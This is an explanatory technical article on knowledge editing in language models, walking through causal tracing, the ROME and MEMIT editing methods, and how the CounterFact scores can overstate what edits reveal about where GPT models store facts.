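# How knowledge-editing metrics shape conclusions about where language models store facts

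## How a fact is located and edited in a language model

Knowledge editing alters some of a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, to change one fact the model has learned without training it again. For example, an edit might make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome while leaving the rest of its output unchanged. Developers want such methods for correcting errors and replacing outdated information. Researchers who study the inner workings of models also use edits to test claims about where a model stores its facts. How much such a test can show depends on the scores used to judge whether an edit has worked.

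The claims under test come from localization, which means identifying the parts of a model responsible for a behavior, here the recall of a fact. Localization is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses knowledge editing as one way that field could support AI safety. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), an influential paper, combined localization with editing. It introduced causal tracing, a method for finding a fact, and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for changing one, and used ROME to check causal tracing.

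### Facts, tokens and layers

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). They turn the subject and relation into a prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", and measure the probability the model gives to "Seattle" as the next word. An edit aims to change the model's answer from the original object, o^c, to the edit target, o*. Triples have a direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" mean the same thing, but Meng and colleagues need two separate edits to change both.

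A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Space Needle" becomes three tokens, "Space", "Need" and "le". The models discussed here are transformers that predict one token at a time, and their computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it. The last subject token, "le", is therefore the first point in the prompt where the model can use the whole name.

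The model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model at the center of the 2022 work, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, which makes it tiny by present standards. Each layer adds two contributions to the state of each token:

h_i^(l) = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^(l) + m_i^(l)

Here h_i^(l) is the state of token i after layer l, a is the contribution of the layer's attention part, and m is the contribution of its feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running state the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and the layers' additions so far, and an addition persists unless a later layer removes it. This makes localization harder, because if the state at layer 20 contains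 "Seattle", any layer up to that point could have added it.

Attention and MLP layers do different jobs. Attention moves information from the state of one token to the state of another, so it is the only route by which anything about the Space Needle can reach the final "of", where the model makes its prediction. An MLP layer works on each token separately. It consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

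m = W_proj σ( W_fc γ(h + a) )

The first matrix, W_fc, expands the state into a vector of neuron activations, typically four times as long. The function σ suppresses some of these activations, and the second matrix, W_proj, maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. The function γ is a rescaling step.

One reason to look for facts in the MLP layers is that they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Another is that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers can be read as a memory. Each neuron has a key in the first matrix, which responds to certain patterns in the text, and a value in the second, which makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students examine the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly.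 The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key, such as passages ending in "substitutes" or passages about television shows. The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that came after the passage that most activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, far above the chance rate of 0.0004%. In the lower layers, the match rate was close to zero.

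Meng and colleagues also use the idea of a memory, but they treat the whole matrix W_proj as one linear associative memory. A key is the full pattern of activations that a subject produces, and a value is the vector that W_proj returns for that pattern. One matrix W can store many pairs (k, v), provided Wk is close to v for each. A single value can also carry several facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, whose activation might retrieve its city, opening year and designer together.

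An MLP can work as a store of this kind when someone builds it to. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tested this by training a transformer around an MLP that already held a set of facts, then swapping in another MLP with different facts. If the transformer's answers changed to match the new facts, it was taking them from the MLP and had not memorized the old ones in its attention weights. The test succeeded, but the transformers departed from the usual design in several ways, including having no residual connections. Causal tracing addressed the separate question of how far ordinary trained models use their MLP layers in this way.

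### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the same prompt through the model three times. In the clean run, the model works normally and the researcher saves all of its internal states. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject tokens, so the model loses much of the information about the subject and the probability of the right answer drops. The restored run starts with the same noisy subject, but the researcher replaces the state at one token and layer with its clean copy and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the right answer returns, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on.

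The tracing effect is the probability that the restoration wins back:

tracing effect = p(o^c | s_noise, r, v(t,ℓ)) − p(o^c | s_noise, r)

In this formula, s_noise is the noisy subject, r is the relation, and v(t,ℓ) is the clean state from token t and layer ℓ. The first term is the probability of the original object in the restored run, and the second is its probability in the corrupted run.

For the Space Needle prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. The noise therefore lowers the probability by 0.922, which is called the total effect. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.501, that state's tracing effect would be 0.5, a little over half of the total effect. If restoring it left the probability at 0.001, its tracing effect would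 be zero.

The experimenter chooses how much noise to add, and this choice affects the result. Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. When the noise had the same standard deviation as the vectors, the corrupted run differed so little from the clean run that there was hardly anything to restore.

They traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Corruption cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points (calculated before rounding). Restoring states had a large effect in two regions of the network. The first, at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, was expected because the model's prediction is read from there. The second, at the last subject token in the middle layers, was a new finding. The effect there peaked at layer 15, where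 restoring a single state out of hundreds recovered 8.7 points on average, a little under half of the total effect.

Meng and colleagues then separated the contributions of the MLP and attention layers in this early region. Restoring only the MLP contribution at the last subject token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, in later layers. Restoring the contribution of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time, which makes these two figures less precise about location than the 8.7. The peak of 6.6 comes from a band of ten of the model's 48 layers, centered on layer 17, and can't be attributed to any one layer in that band.

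Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers were necessary for this effect. They restored a clean state as before, but froze the MLP contributions at that token at their corrupted values so that the restored state could not change them. The lowest layers then lost their causal effect, while higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. This is consistent with the idea that a clean early state helps only because the MLP layers above it process it, whereas a higher state already contains the result.

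Individual prompts vary considerably around the averages. In a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name rather than the last. In one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" made little difference. In some low-confidence cases, no group of MLP contributions within the subject's name stood out.

Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these traces that middle MLP layers take in a state that encodes the subject and output properties that the model has memorized about it. In their account, these outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the last token. The hypothesis places a fact in the middle MLP layers, at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues also conjectured, though this is less often noticed, that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of those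 layers.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing across 17 models. Early MLP layers again had the larger effects in GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers did in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. However, cutting those attention layers out of the trace barely lowered the effect. Their importance reappeared only under a harsher intervention that set module outputs to zero.

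In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers that a subject must pass through for the model to answer correctly. On 2,000 prompts per model, the set averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the starting vectors as one layer. The layers were often not adjacent. In more than 80% of cases, the search also found a second, deeper set that let the model answer correctly, although it is unclear whether the models use these alternatives when nobody intervenes. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

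### Editing with ROME and MEMIT

ROME builds on the 2022 hypothesis that an MLP layer holds facts as pairs of keys and values. If so, writing a new pair into the layer should change the fact. Given a new triple (s, r, o*) and a layer to edit, ROME changes only that layer's W_proj matrix. The averaged tracing results guide the choice of layer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, the default is layer 6.

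The first step is to choose the key, k*. The editor runs the model on short random texts that end with the subject and records the neuron activations at the last subject token, just before W_proj. These activations vary with the preceding text, so the editor averages them to get k*.

The second step is to optimize the value, v*. This is the vector that the MLP layer would have to put out at the last subject token for the model to complete the prompt with the edit target. Gradient descent finds it by minimizing a loss with two terms:

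L(z) = average over j of [ −log p(o* | x_j + p) ] + KL( predictions after "s is a" with z ‖ the same predictions without z )

Here z is the candidate vector, p is the prompt, and x_j is one of the random texts placed before the prompt. The first term falls as the edit target becomes more probable. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It penalizes changes in how the model continues a phrase such as "Space Needle is a". To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model, the search looks for a vector that makes "Paris" likely but keeps the model treating the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. This step does not change the model's weights.

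The third step inserts the pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W is the old W_proj and Ŵ the edited one, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. The full set of those keys is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the model's activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the edit requires and the value the old matrix returns for k*, and the denominator is a single number that scales this difference.

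Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives v*, as intended, because the denominator cancels and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*). For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. That number is near zero for keys unrelated to k* and larger for keys that resemble it, so editing a fact about the Space Needle is most likely to alter facts about similar subjects. The update is called "rank-one" because the matrix it adds is the product of one column and one row.

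The formula comes from a least-squares problem. Let V be the matrix of values for the keys in K. Among matrices that return v* for k*, Ŵ minimizes the error on the old pairs, ‖ŴK − V‖. If W already fits those pairs as well as any matrix can, then WC = VKᵀ. The new constraint changes this condition to ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ, and subtracting the first equation from the second gives the update. The derivation therefore assumes that training made W_proj an optimal store of pairs, which is part of what the experiment was meant to test.

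*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits a range of MLP layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. MEMIT first computes the state at the top layer of the range that would express the new fact. It then works upward through the range, changing each layer's W_proj so that every layer supplies a roughly equal share of the difference between the old state and the new one.

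None of these calculations depends on where the model stored the old fact. Researchers search for v*, a layer output that makes the model produce the edit target, and they can run the whole procedure at layer 2 or layer 40 as easily as at the layer they would choose from tracing.

### From a changed fact to a location

Causal tracing examines activations, which exist only while the model processes a prompt, but a claim about storage concerns weights, which persist between prompts. Meng and colleagues used editing to connect the two. In their view, replacing (s, r, o^c) with (s, r, o*) in a way that generalizes to new wordings without affecting other subjects would demonstrate a fine-grained understanding of how the model stores associations. In an example on the paper's project page, after an edit to a single statement about the Eiffel Tower, the model places the tower in Rome when prompted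 about travel from Berlin and suggests places in Rome when asked what is nearby.

The same reasoning is common elsewhere in interpretability. Hase and colleagues, who went on to find that tracing effects do not predict where edits succeed, cite many studies that validate a localization by changing the identified component and checking that the behavior changes too. Applied to facts, the inference is that if editing a place in the model changes a fact, the fact was stored there. This inference relies on a score to show that the fact changed and a comparison with other places to show that the location made the difference.

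## The CounterFact scores and the 2022 claim that editing confirmed the location

An edit that only makes a model repeat one new sentence has done little to change a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, an early version of the ROME paper, distinguished saying a fact from knowing it. They looked for two signs of knowledge. The first was generalization, meaning that the edit carries over to other wordings, and the second was specificity, meaning that it leaves other facts unchanged. For example, an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location should leave the Louvre in Paris. Existing tests did not measure both well enough, so they built a dataset called CounterFact and a set of scores. These scores were the main evidence for their claim that editing had confirmed where the model stores facts.

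### Why the older test was not enough

Earlier work on editing often used Zero-Shot Relation Extraction (zsRE), a question-answering dataset. Each zsRE record contains a question whose answer is to be edited, a rewording of that question, and a question about an unrelated fact. In one record, the edit concerns the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service, and the unrelated question is about when a strike in Australia ended. An edit succeeds if the right answer becomes the model's top prediction. The specificity score is the model's accuracy on the unrelated questions after the edit.

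Meng and colleagues ran ROME and several other editing methods on 10,000 of these records, and the specificity score barely changed. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 before editing and between 23.2 and 24.9 afterwards, depending on the method. The researchers concluded that the score was not a sensitive measure of damage. An edit is most likely to disturb facts about subjects similar to the edited one, and a question drawn at random from a large pool will rarely concern such a subject. Results on CounterFact later supported this conclusion. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered specificity by one point on zsRE but lowered the corresponding CounterFact score by almost 38 points.

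The zsRE edits were also easy in one respect, because they install true facts and the unedited model already answered 22.2% of the questions correctly. In 2021, Peter Hase and other co-authors had observed that tests of editing often used answers to which the model already assigned a high probability, which makes editing look easier than it is. Edits that install false facts avoid much of this problem, because the model usually gives the false answer a low probability before the edit.

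### What a CounterFact record contains

CounterFact has 21,919 records, each built around a false statement. Meng and colleagues took true triples and sentence templates from ParaRel, an existing collection of facts in several wordings. For each triple, they replaced the original object with another object that occurs with the same relation, so a city replaces a city and a sport replaces a sport. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, using the edit prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The rest of the record consists of material for scoring the edit:

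- Two paraphrase prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in".
- Ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects for which the original object is correct. Here they concern organizations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent.
- Generation prompts that call for the fact without asking for it directly, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including".
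- Reference texts, which are Wikipedia articles about subjects that really do have the edit target as their object.

Some of the paraphrase prompts are harder than simple rewordings because they also include irrelevant text, and the edit has to work despite both changes. For example, one record changes the football player Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender, and one of its paraphrase prompts opens with a sentence about the Indomalayan realm, a biogeographic region, before it gets to Snow's position.

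Meng and colleagues chose these neighbors because they expected subjects with the same object to lie close together in the model's internal representations, and so to be more vulnerable to an edit than subjects chosen at random. However, the neighborhood prompts all use the same relation as the edit and concern other subjects, so they cannot test whether editing the model to place Gazi University in Glasgow also changed its output about when the university opened or what it teaches.

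### How the scores work

The three main scores each compare two probabilities in the edited model:

efficacy score (ES) = share of edit prompts on which p(o*) > p(o^c)

paraphrase score (PS) = share of paraphrase prompts on which p(o*) > p(o^c)

neighborhood score (NS) = share of neighborhood prompts on which p(o^c) > p(o*)

Each score also has a magnitude version, which is the mean difference between the same two probabilities, in percentage points. The difference is p(o*) − p(o^c) for efficacy and paraphrase prompts and p(o^c) − p(o*) for neighborhood prompts. The magnitude depends on the size of the gap, whereas a prompt on which the edit target leads by one point counts the same in the score as one on which it leads by ninety.

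The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

A harmonic mean stays low if any of its parts is very low. One editor that Meng and colleagues trained specially on CounterFact scored 100.0 on efficacy and 97.0 on paraphrase, but only 5.5 on neighborhood. The ordinary average of these scores is 67.5, while the harmonic mean is 14.9.

Two further scores use text that the edited model writes. The fluency score, generation entropy, is meant to catch excessive repetition. Meng and colleagues give the formula in the paper on MEMIT:

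GE = −( ⅔ Σ f₂(k) log₂ f₂(k) + 4⁄3 Σ f₃(k) log₂ f₃(k) )

Here f₂ and f₃ are the frequencies of each two-word and three-word sequence in the text. If a model writes nothing but "medicine medicine medicine", the text has only one distinct sequence of each length, so the entropy is zero. Varied text has higher entropy. The published tables use a scale on which unedited GPT-2 XL scores 626.6.

The consistency score compares the model's text about the edited subject with the reference texts. After the edit to Gazi University, for example, the model's text should share more words with articles about institutions in Glasgow. The score represents each text as a list of word counts, with more weight on rarer words (TF-IDF), and measures how similar the two lists are (cosine similarity). The overall score leaves out fluency, consistency and the three margins.

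### What the pairwise comparison lets through

A model can get an efficacy score of 100 without answering with the edit target. Suppose that after the edit to Gazi University the model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 2%, "Ankara" 1% and "Istanbul" 30%. The edit passes because the score compares only the edit target, "Glasgow", with the original object, "Ankara". It would fail under the zsRE rule, which requires the edit target to be the top prediction. CounterFact was therefore a more lenient test of whether an edit had inserted the new fact, although it was a stricter test of damage to other facts.

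The neighborhood score is lenient in the same way. If an edit lowers the model's probability for "Ankara" as the home of the Turkish Red Crescent from 40% to 2%, it has considerably damaged that fact, but the prompt still counts as undamaged as long as "Glasgow" stays below 2%.

Meng and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem in the MEMIT paper, writing that an edit that passes the efficacy comparison has succeeded "at a superficial level". They therefore also tested generalization, specificity and fluency. But the paraphrase and neighborhood scores rest on the same comparison between two objects, so adding them does not remove the weakness.

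The overall CounterFact score can rise even when editing damages the model. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues used ROME to make 10,000 edits in GPT-J one after another, far more than the method can handle. The damaged model had efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores of 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2 on CounterFact, about what choosing at random between the two objects would give. Its overall score was 50.3, more than double the unedited model's 22.4. On zsRE, which requires the right answer to come first, the same method at the same scale had an overall score of only 2.6. CounterFact's consistency score also showed the damage, falling from 29.4 to 3.3.

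Fine-tuning on 10,000 edits gave a more misleading result. Judged only by their overall score of 67.6, the edits would have looked moderately successful. Efficacy and paraphrase scores were 99.4 and 77.0, but generation entropy had fallen from 622.4 to 293.9, which Meng and colleagues describe as complete generation failure.

These scores are still in use. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) both define efficacy and paraphrase by the same pairwise comparison. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) describes the efficacy score as a measure of whether the model can correctly recall the new object, but still calculates it by that comparison, which does not require correct recall.

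### The results on GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several other methods on 7,500 CounterFact records. Plain fine-tuning changes the W_proj matrix of a single layer by gradient descent to make the edit target more probable. Constrained fine-tuning does the same but limits how much each weight can change. Knowledge Editor (KE) and MEND each use a second network trained to predict suitable weight changes. The "margin" columns contain the magnitude versions of the scores.

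| Method | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Paraphrase margin | Neighborhood | Neighborhood margin | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | −5.0 | 78.1 | 5.0 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 46.6 | 40.4 | −6.2 | 607.1 | 40.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 28.9 | 70.3 | 3.5 | 621.4 | 37.4 |
| KE | 52.2 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 14.6 | 30.9 | −11.0 | 586.6 | 31.2 |
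| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 12.2 | 37.9 | −11.6 | 624.2 | 34.8 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 62.7 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 621.9 | 41.9 |

ROME was the best of these methods. It was the only one with both a high paraphrase score and a high neighborhood score, and it had the highest consistency score.

The two kinds of fine-tuning have almost the same overall score but fail in opposite ways. Plain fine-tuning usually carried the edit over to new wordings, with a paraphrase score of 87.9, but its neighborhood score was only 40.4. For example, after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that another physicist, Robert Millikan, studied the physical and biological aspects of the human mind. Constrained fine-tuning left most neighboring facts unchanged, with a score of 70.3, but fewer than half of its paraphrase prompts passed. The overall score hides this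 difference, which matters for understanding what an edit did inside the model.

The neighborhood scores are meaningful only in comparison with the unedited model's score. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL assigns the original object a higher probability than the new one on 78.1% of neighborhood prompts, because it hasn't learned all of the facts involved. An edit to one university gives the model no new information about other organizations in Ankara, so 78.1 is in practice close to the ceiling, and ROME's 75.4 is 2.7 points below the unedited model. This also limits the overall score. With perfect efficacy and paraphrase scores and a neighborhood score of 78.1, it would be about 91.5, so ROME's 89.2 is close to the highest score any method could be expected to reach.

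The margins show weaker generalization than the scores do. Under ROME, the edit target led the original object by an average of 97.9 points on the edit prompts and 62.7 points on the paraphrase prompts, a drop of more than a third. The score fell only from 100.0 to 96.4, so a reader who looked at the scores alone might conclude that edits carry over to new wordings almost intact.

Scores and margins can rank methods differently. KE has a higher paraphrase score than constrained fine-tuning, 75.4 against 48.7, but its average margin is about half as large, 14.6 against 28.9. KE moved the edit target just ahead of the original object on many prompts, whereas constrained fine-tuning had a larger effect on fewer prompts. In GPT-2 Medium, a smaller model, constrained fine-tuning passed 68.5% of paraphrase prompts with an average margin of 6.1 points. It would be hard to argue that the model had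 learned a new fact in most of those cases.

### What human readers noticed

Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to judge text generated by the models. For each of 50 false facts, the volunteers compared passages from unedited GPT-2 XL, the model after a ROME edit, and the model after constrained fine-tuning. They ranked the passages for consistency with the false fact and for fluency, giving 150 rankings of each kind.

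On consistency, the volunteers agreed with the automatic scores. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than the text from constrained fine-tuning. One edit made the model describe the hockey player Marián Hossa as a baseball player. Prompted about Hossa's greatest weakness, the edited model wrote that he lacked a good fastball, and all three volunteers who read the passage ranked it first for consistency.

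The volunteers disagreed with the automatic score on fluency. ROME and constrained fine-tuning had nearly the same generation entropy (621.9 and 621.4), but the volunteers were 1.3 times less likely to rate ROME's text as the more fluent. For example, after ROME made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, the Albanian capital, the model produced a passage of loosely connected remarks about China's economy. All three readers judged this passage the most consistent with the edit, but all three judged the one from constrained fine-tuning the most fluent. Generation entropy depends on how varied the word sequences are, so this kind of incoherence has little effect on it.

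The evaluation was small, and all of the ROME passages came from edits at one layer. The results support the claim that ROME changes facts more deeply than constrained fine-tuning does, but they cannot show whether ROME would have done as well at other layers.

### The layer sweep

For a claim about location, the important comparison is between the same edit made in different places. Meng and colleagues made ROME edits at many layers of GPT-2 XL and also varied the token from which ROME takes its key. They plotted four measures of the results, three of generalization and one of specificity.

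Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Edits at earlier or later tokens did poorly on one or both measures. Generalization was highest at layer 18, close to the causal tracing peaks at layers 15 and 17. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the MLP layers identified by tracing store facts. They thought it suggested an accurate understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

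The agreement is evidence that tracing revealed something about how the model recalls facts, since otherwise there would be no reason to expect the best token and layers for editing to match the tracing results so closely. How much it shows about particular layers depends on how sharply the editing scores peak, and the text accompanying the sweep gives the position of the peak but not the scores elsewhere. A sharp peak at layer 18 would single out a few layers. If the scores fell gradually, edits at layers with weak tracing effects would work almost as well, and success at layer 18 would be weak evidence of where the fact had been stored.

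The main results suggest that efficacy scores would have done little to confirm the location. Plain fine-tuning edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning edited layer 0 and ROME edited layer 18, yet all three had efficacy scores of at least 99.1. Because the methods differ, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer, but it does show that edits at layer 0 and layer 18 can both have efficacy scores near 100.

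Meng and colleagues chose the layers for fine-tuning by testing different layers on 50 records and keeping the settings that scored best, rather than by using causal tracing. The best settings used layers 0 and 1 for GPT-2 XL. For GPT-J, they used layer 0 with the constraint and layer 21 without it. If the best layer to edit is the one where the model stores its facts, the storage location seems to depend on the editing method. A defender of the 2022 conclusion could reply that only edits that are both general and specific count as evidence, and that fine-tuning fails on one or the other. That reply has some force, but it makes the case for the location depend on ROME's success alone.

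### Two further comparisons

Meng and colleagues also compared MLP edits with attention edits. To test the separate role their hypothesis gives late attention, they edited the attention weights at layer 33, near the center of the late attention effect in the traces, and scored the results on 350 records. According to the paper's project page, these edits had fair efficacy and specificity, but Meng and colleagues found that they completely failed to generalize. After an attention edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model repeated the new location when the prompt closely matched the edit. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it called the tower a symbol of France, whereas after the equivalent ROME edit it answered that the tower was the symbol of Rome.

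The attention edits' poor generalization fits the idea that MLP layers are involved in storing a fact and late attention layers in stating it. However, the attention edits used constrained fine-tuning instead of ROME. Constrained fine-tuning also generalized poorly when Meng and colleagues applied it to an MLP layer, so some of the failure may come from the method. A fairer comparison would have used the same method in both places, although ROME's formula is specific to MLP layers.

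In the second comparison, from the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues edited five sets of MLP layers in GPT-J, four in the region with strong tracing effects and one among the late layers. The late-layer edits were considerably worse, and Meng and colleagues concluded that this confirmed the importance of the causal analysis. The experiment is good evidence that late layers are a poor place for MEMIT edits. But because only one set was outside that region, it doesn't show how well tracing distinguishes among the other layers.

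There is also reason to expect late edits to fail no matter where the old fact was stored. If later attention layers carry information from the last subject token to the end of the prompt, as Meng and colleagues hold, a new value written after most of that information has moved will have less influence on the answer. The middle layers could be a good place to insert a fact simply because the subject is already recognizable there and enough layers remain to use the new value.

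### The conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact

The conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well limits what the sweep can prove. Meng and colleagues based it partly on a 2021 finding by Zhao and others that reordering a transformer's layers had little effect on its behavior. Meng and colleagues reasoned that if the layers are so nearly interchangeable, no single middle layer needs to have a special role.

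"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced ROME as a test of this idea, and ROME's scores are strong evidence that a single middle layer can store an arbitrary new fact. But a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show that the model stored the old fact there. Under the paper's own conjecture, the model might have stored the Space Needle's original location at layer 14, at layer 20 or across several layers, and an edit at layer 18 could have succeeded just as well.

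The conjecture and the sweep are compatible if "where" refers to the middle layers as a group. Edits to those layers should then succeed about equally often, and edits to other layers should succeed less often. On this reading, the 2022 evidence supports the claim that facts in general are stored in the middle layers, but not the stronger claim that tracing can find the layer holding a particular fact.

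The sweep could not have tested that stronger claim, because it compared only the average tracing effect and the average edit score at each layer. These averages could peak at nearly the same layer even if the facts with the strongest tracing effects there were no easier to edit at that layer than other facts. Testing the claim requires comparing the tracing effect and the edit score fact by fact, which Hase and colleagues did in 2023.

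## The 2023 finding that edits succeed where tracing does not place the fact

The 2022 layer sweep compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues instead tested, for each fact, whether an edit works better at the layers where that fact has a larger tracing effect.

The two comparisons can give different results because individual facts often differ from the average. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, many had their largest tracing effect at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9 of that model (3 to 8 in the numbering of Meng and colleagues, which starts at 0), yet it changes most facts successfully. If a fact's location determines where to edit it, a fact whose tracing effect peaks at layer 18 should be easier to change there than at layer 6.

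### Matching each edit to a tracing effect

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept only the facts that GPT-J already knew, so that each fact was there to locate. They counted a fact as known if its original object appeared in the first 36 tokens GPT-J generated after the prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. In the CounterFact record that moves the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden, for example, the original object is Spain. GPT-J passed this test on 32.6% of the facts, which left 652.

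They then needed two numbers for each fact at each layer. One was the tracing effect, which they expressed as a fraction of the total effect:

fractional tracing effect = [ p(o^c | s_noise, r, v(t,ℓ)) − p(o^c | s_noise, r) ] / [ p(o^c | s, r) − p(o^c | s_noise, r) ]

A value of 0 means restoring the state had no effect on the probability, and 1 means it brought back the full original probability. Without this scaling, the measured effect would always be small for facts to which the model assigns a low probability.

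Hase and colleagues traced only the MLP layers and restored five adjacent layers at a time, so the value for layer 9 comes from restoring layers 7 to 11. For each layer, they used the largest effect at any token. The width of this window affects where facts appear to be stored. At the ends of the network, part of the window falls outside the model, so fewer layers are restored, which puts the first and last layers at a disadvantage. Narrower windows moved the peaks toward both ends. The number of facts that appear to lie outside MEMIT's range therefore depends partly on how they were traced.

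The other number was the success of an edit at that layer. Hase and colleagues edited each fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at layer 6, the default. Each edit started from the original model. Beforehand, they had tuned the editing methods on 100 CounterFact facts at layer 6, choosing settings with a high rewrite score that did not exceed 99%. They didn't use stronger settings because they wanted to avoid worsening the paraphrase and neighborhood scores to gain the last fraction of a point in rewrite score.

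### The rewrite score and the other normalized scores

The original CounterFact scores record only which of two objects is more probable. Hase and colleagues replaced them with three scores based on how much an edit changes the probability of the edit target. Below, p is a probability in the original model, p′ is the corresponding probability after the edit, r′ is a rewording of the relation, and s′ is a neighboring subject.

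rewrite score = [ p′(o* | s, r) − p(o* | s, r) ] / [ 1 − p(o* | s, r) ]

normalized paraphrase score = [ p′(o* | s, r′) − p(o* | s, r′) ] / [ 1 − p(o* | s, r′) ], averaged over the available rewordings

normalized neighborhood score = 1 − | p′(o* | s′, r) − p(o* | s′, r) | / ( 0.5 + | p(o* | s′, r) − 0.5 | )

The rewrite score divides the rise in the edit target's probability by the largest rise possible. Suppose an edit to Gazi University raises "Glasgow" from 0.1% to 2% while "Ankara" falls to 1%. The edit passes the 2022 efficacy comparison, but its rewrite score is only 0.02. A score of 0.9 would require the edited model to give "Glasgow" a probability of about 90%. The rewrite score is therefore a much stricter test of whether the model produces the new answer, although it covers only the prompt used for the edit.

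The denominator of the neighborhood score is the larger of p and 1 − p, the greatest distance the probability could move in either direction. If an edit to Gazi University raises the probability of "Glasgow" as the home of the Turkish Red Crescent from 1% to 34%, the score is about 0.67. If the probability stays at 1%, the score is 1.

This score also has a gap, because its formula leaves out the original object. An edit could cut the probability of "Ankara" for the Turkish Red Crescent from 40% to 2%, and the neighborhood score would still be perfect if the probability of "Glasgow" did not change. The 2022 version would at least count a failure if "Ankara" became less likely than "Glasgow". Normalizing the scores made them more informative about the edit target but, in this respect, less informative about damage to neighboring facts.

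Hase and colleagues used the rewrite score as their main measure because ROME's objective is to raise the edit target's probability on the edit prompt.

### What they found for ROME

ROME's mean rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except layer 28, the last in the model. Edits at layer 1 or layer 25 therefore raised the probability of the edit target nearly as much as edits at the layer chosen from averaged tracing results.

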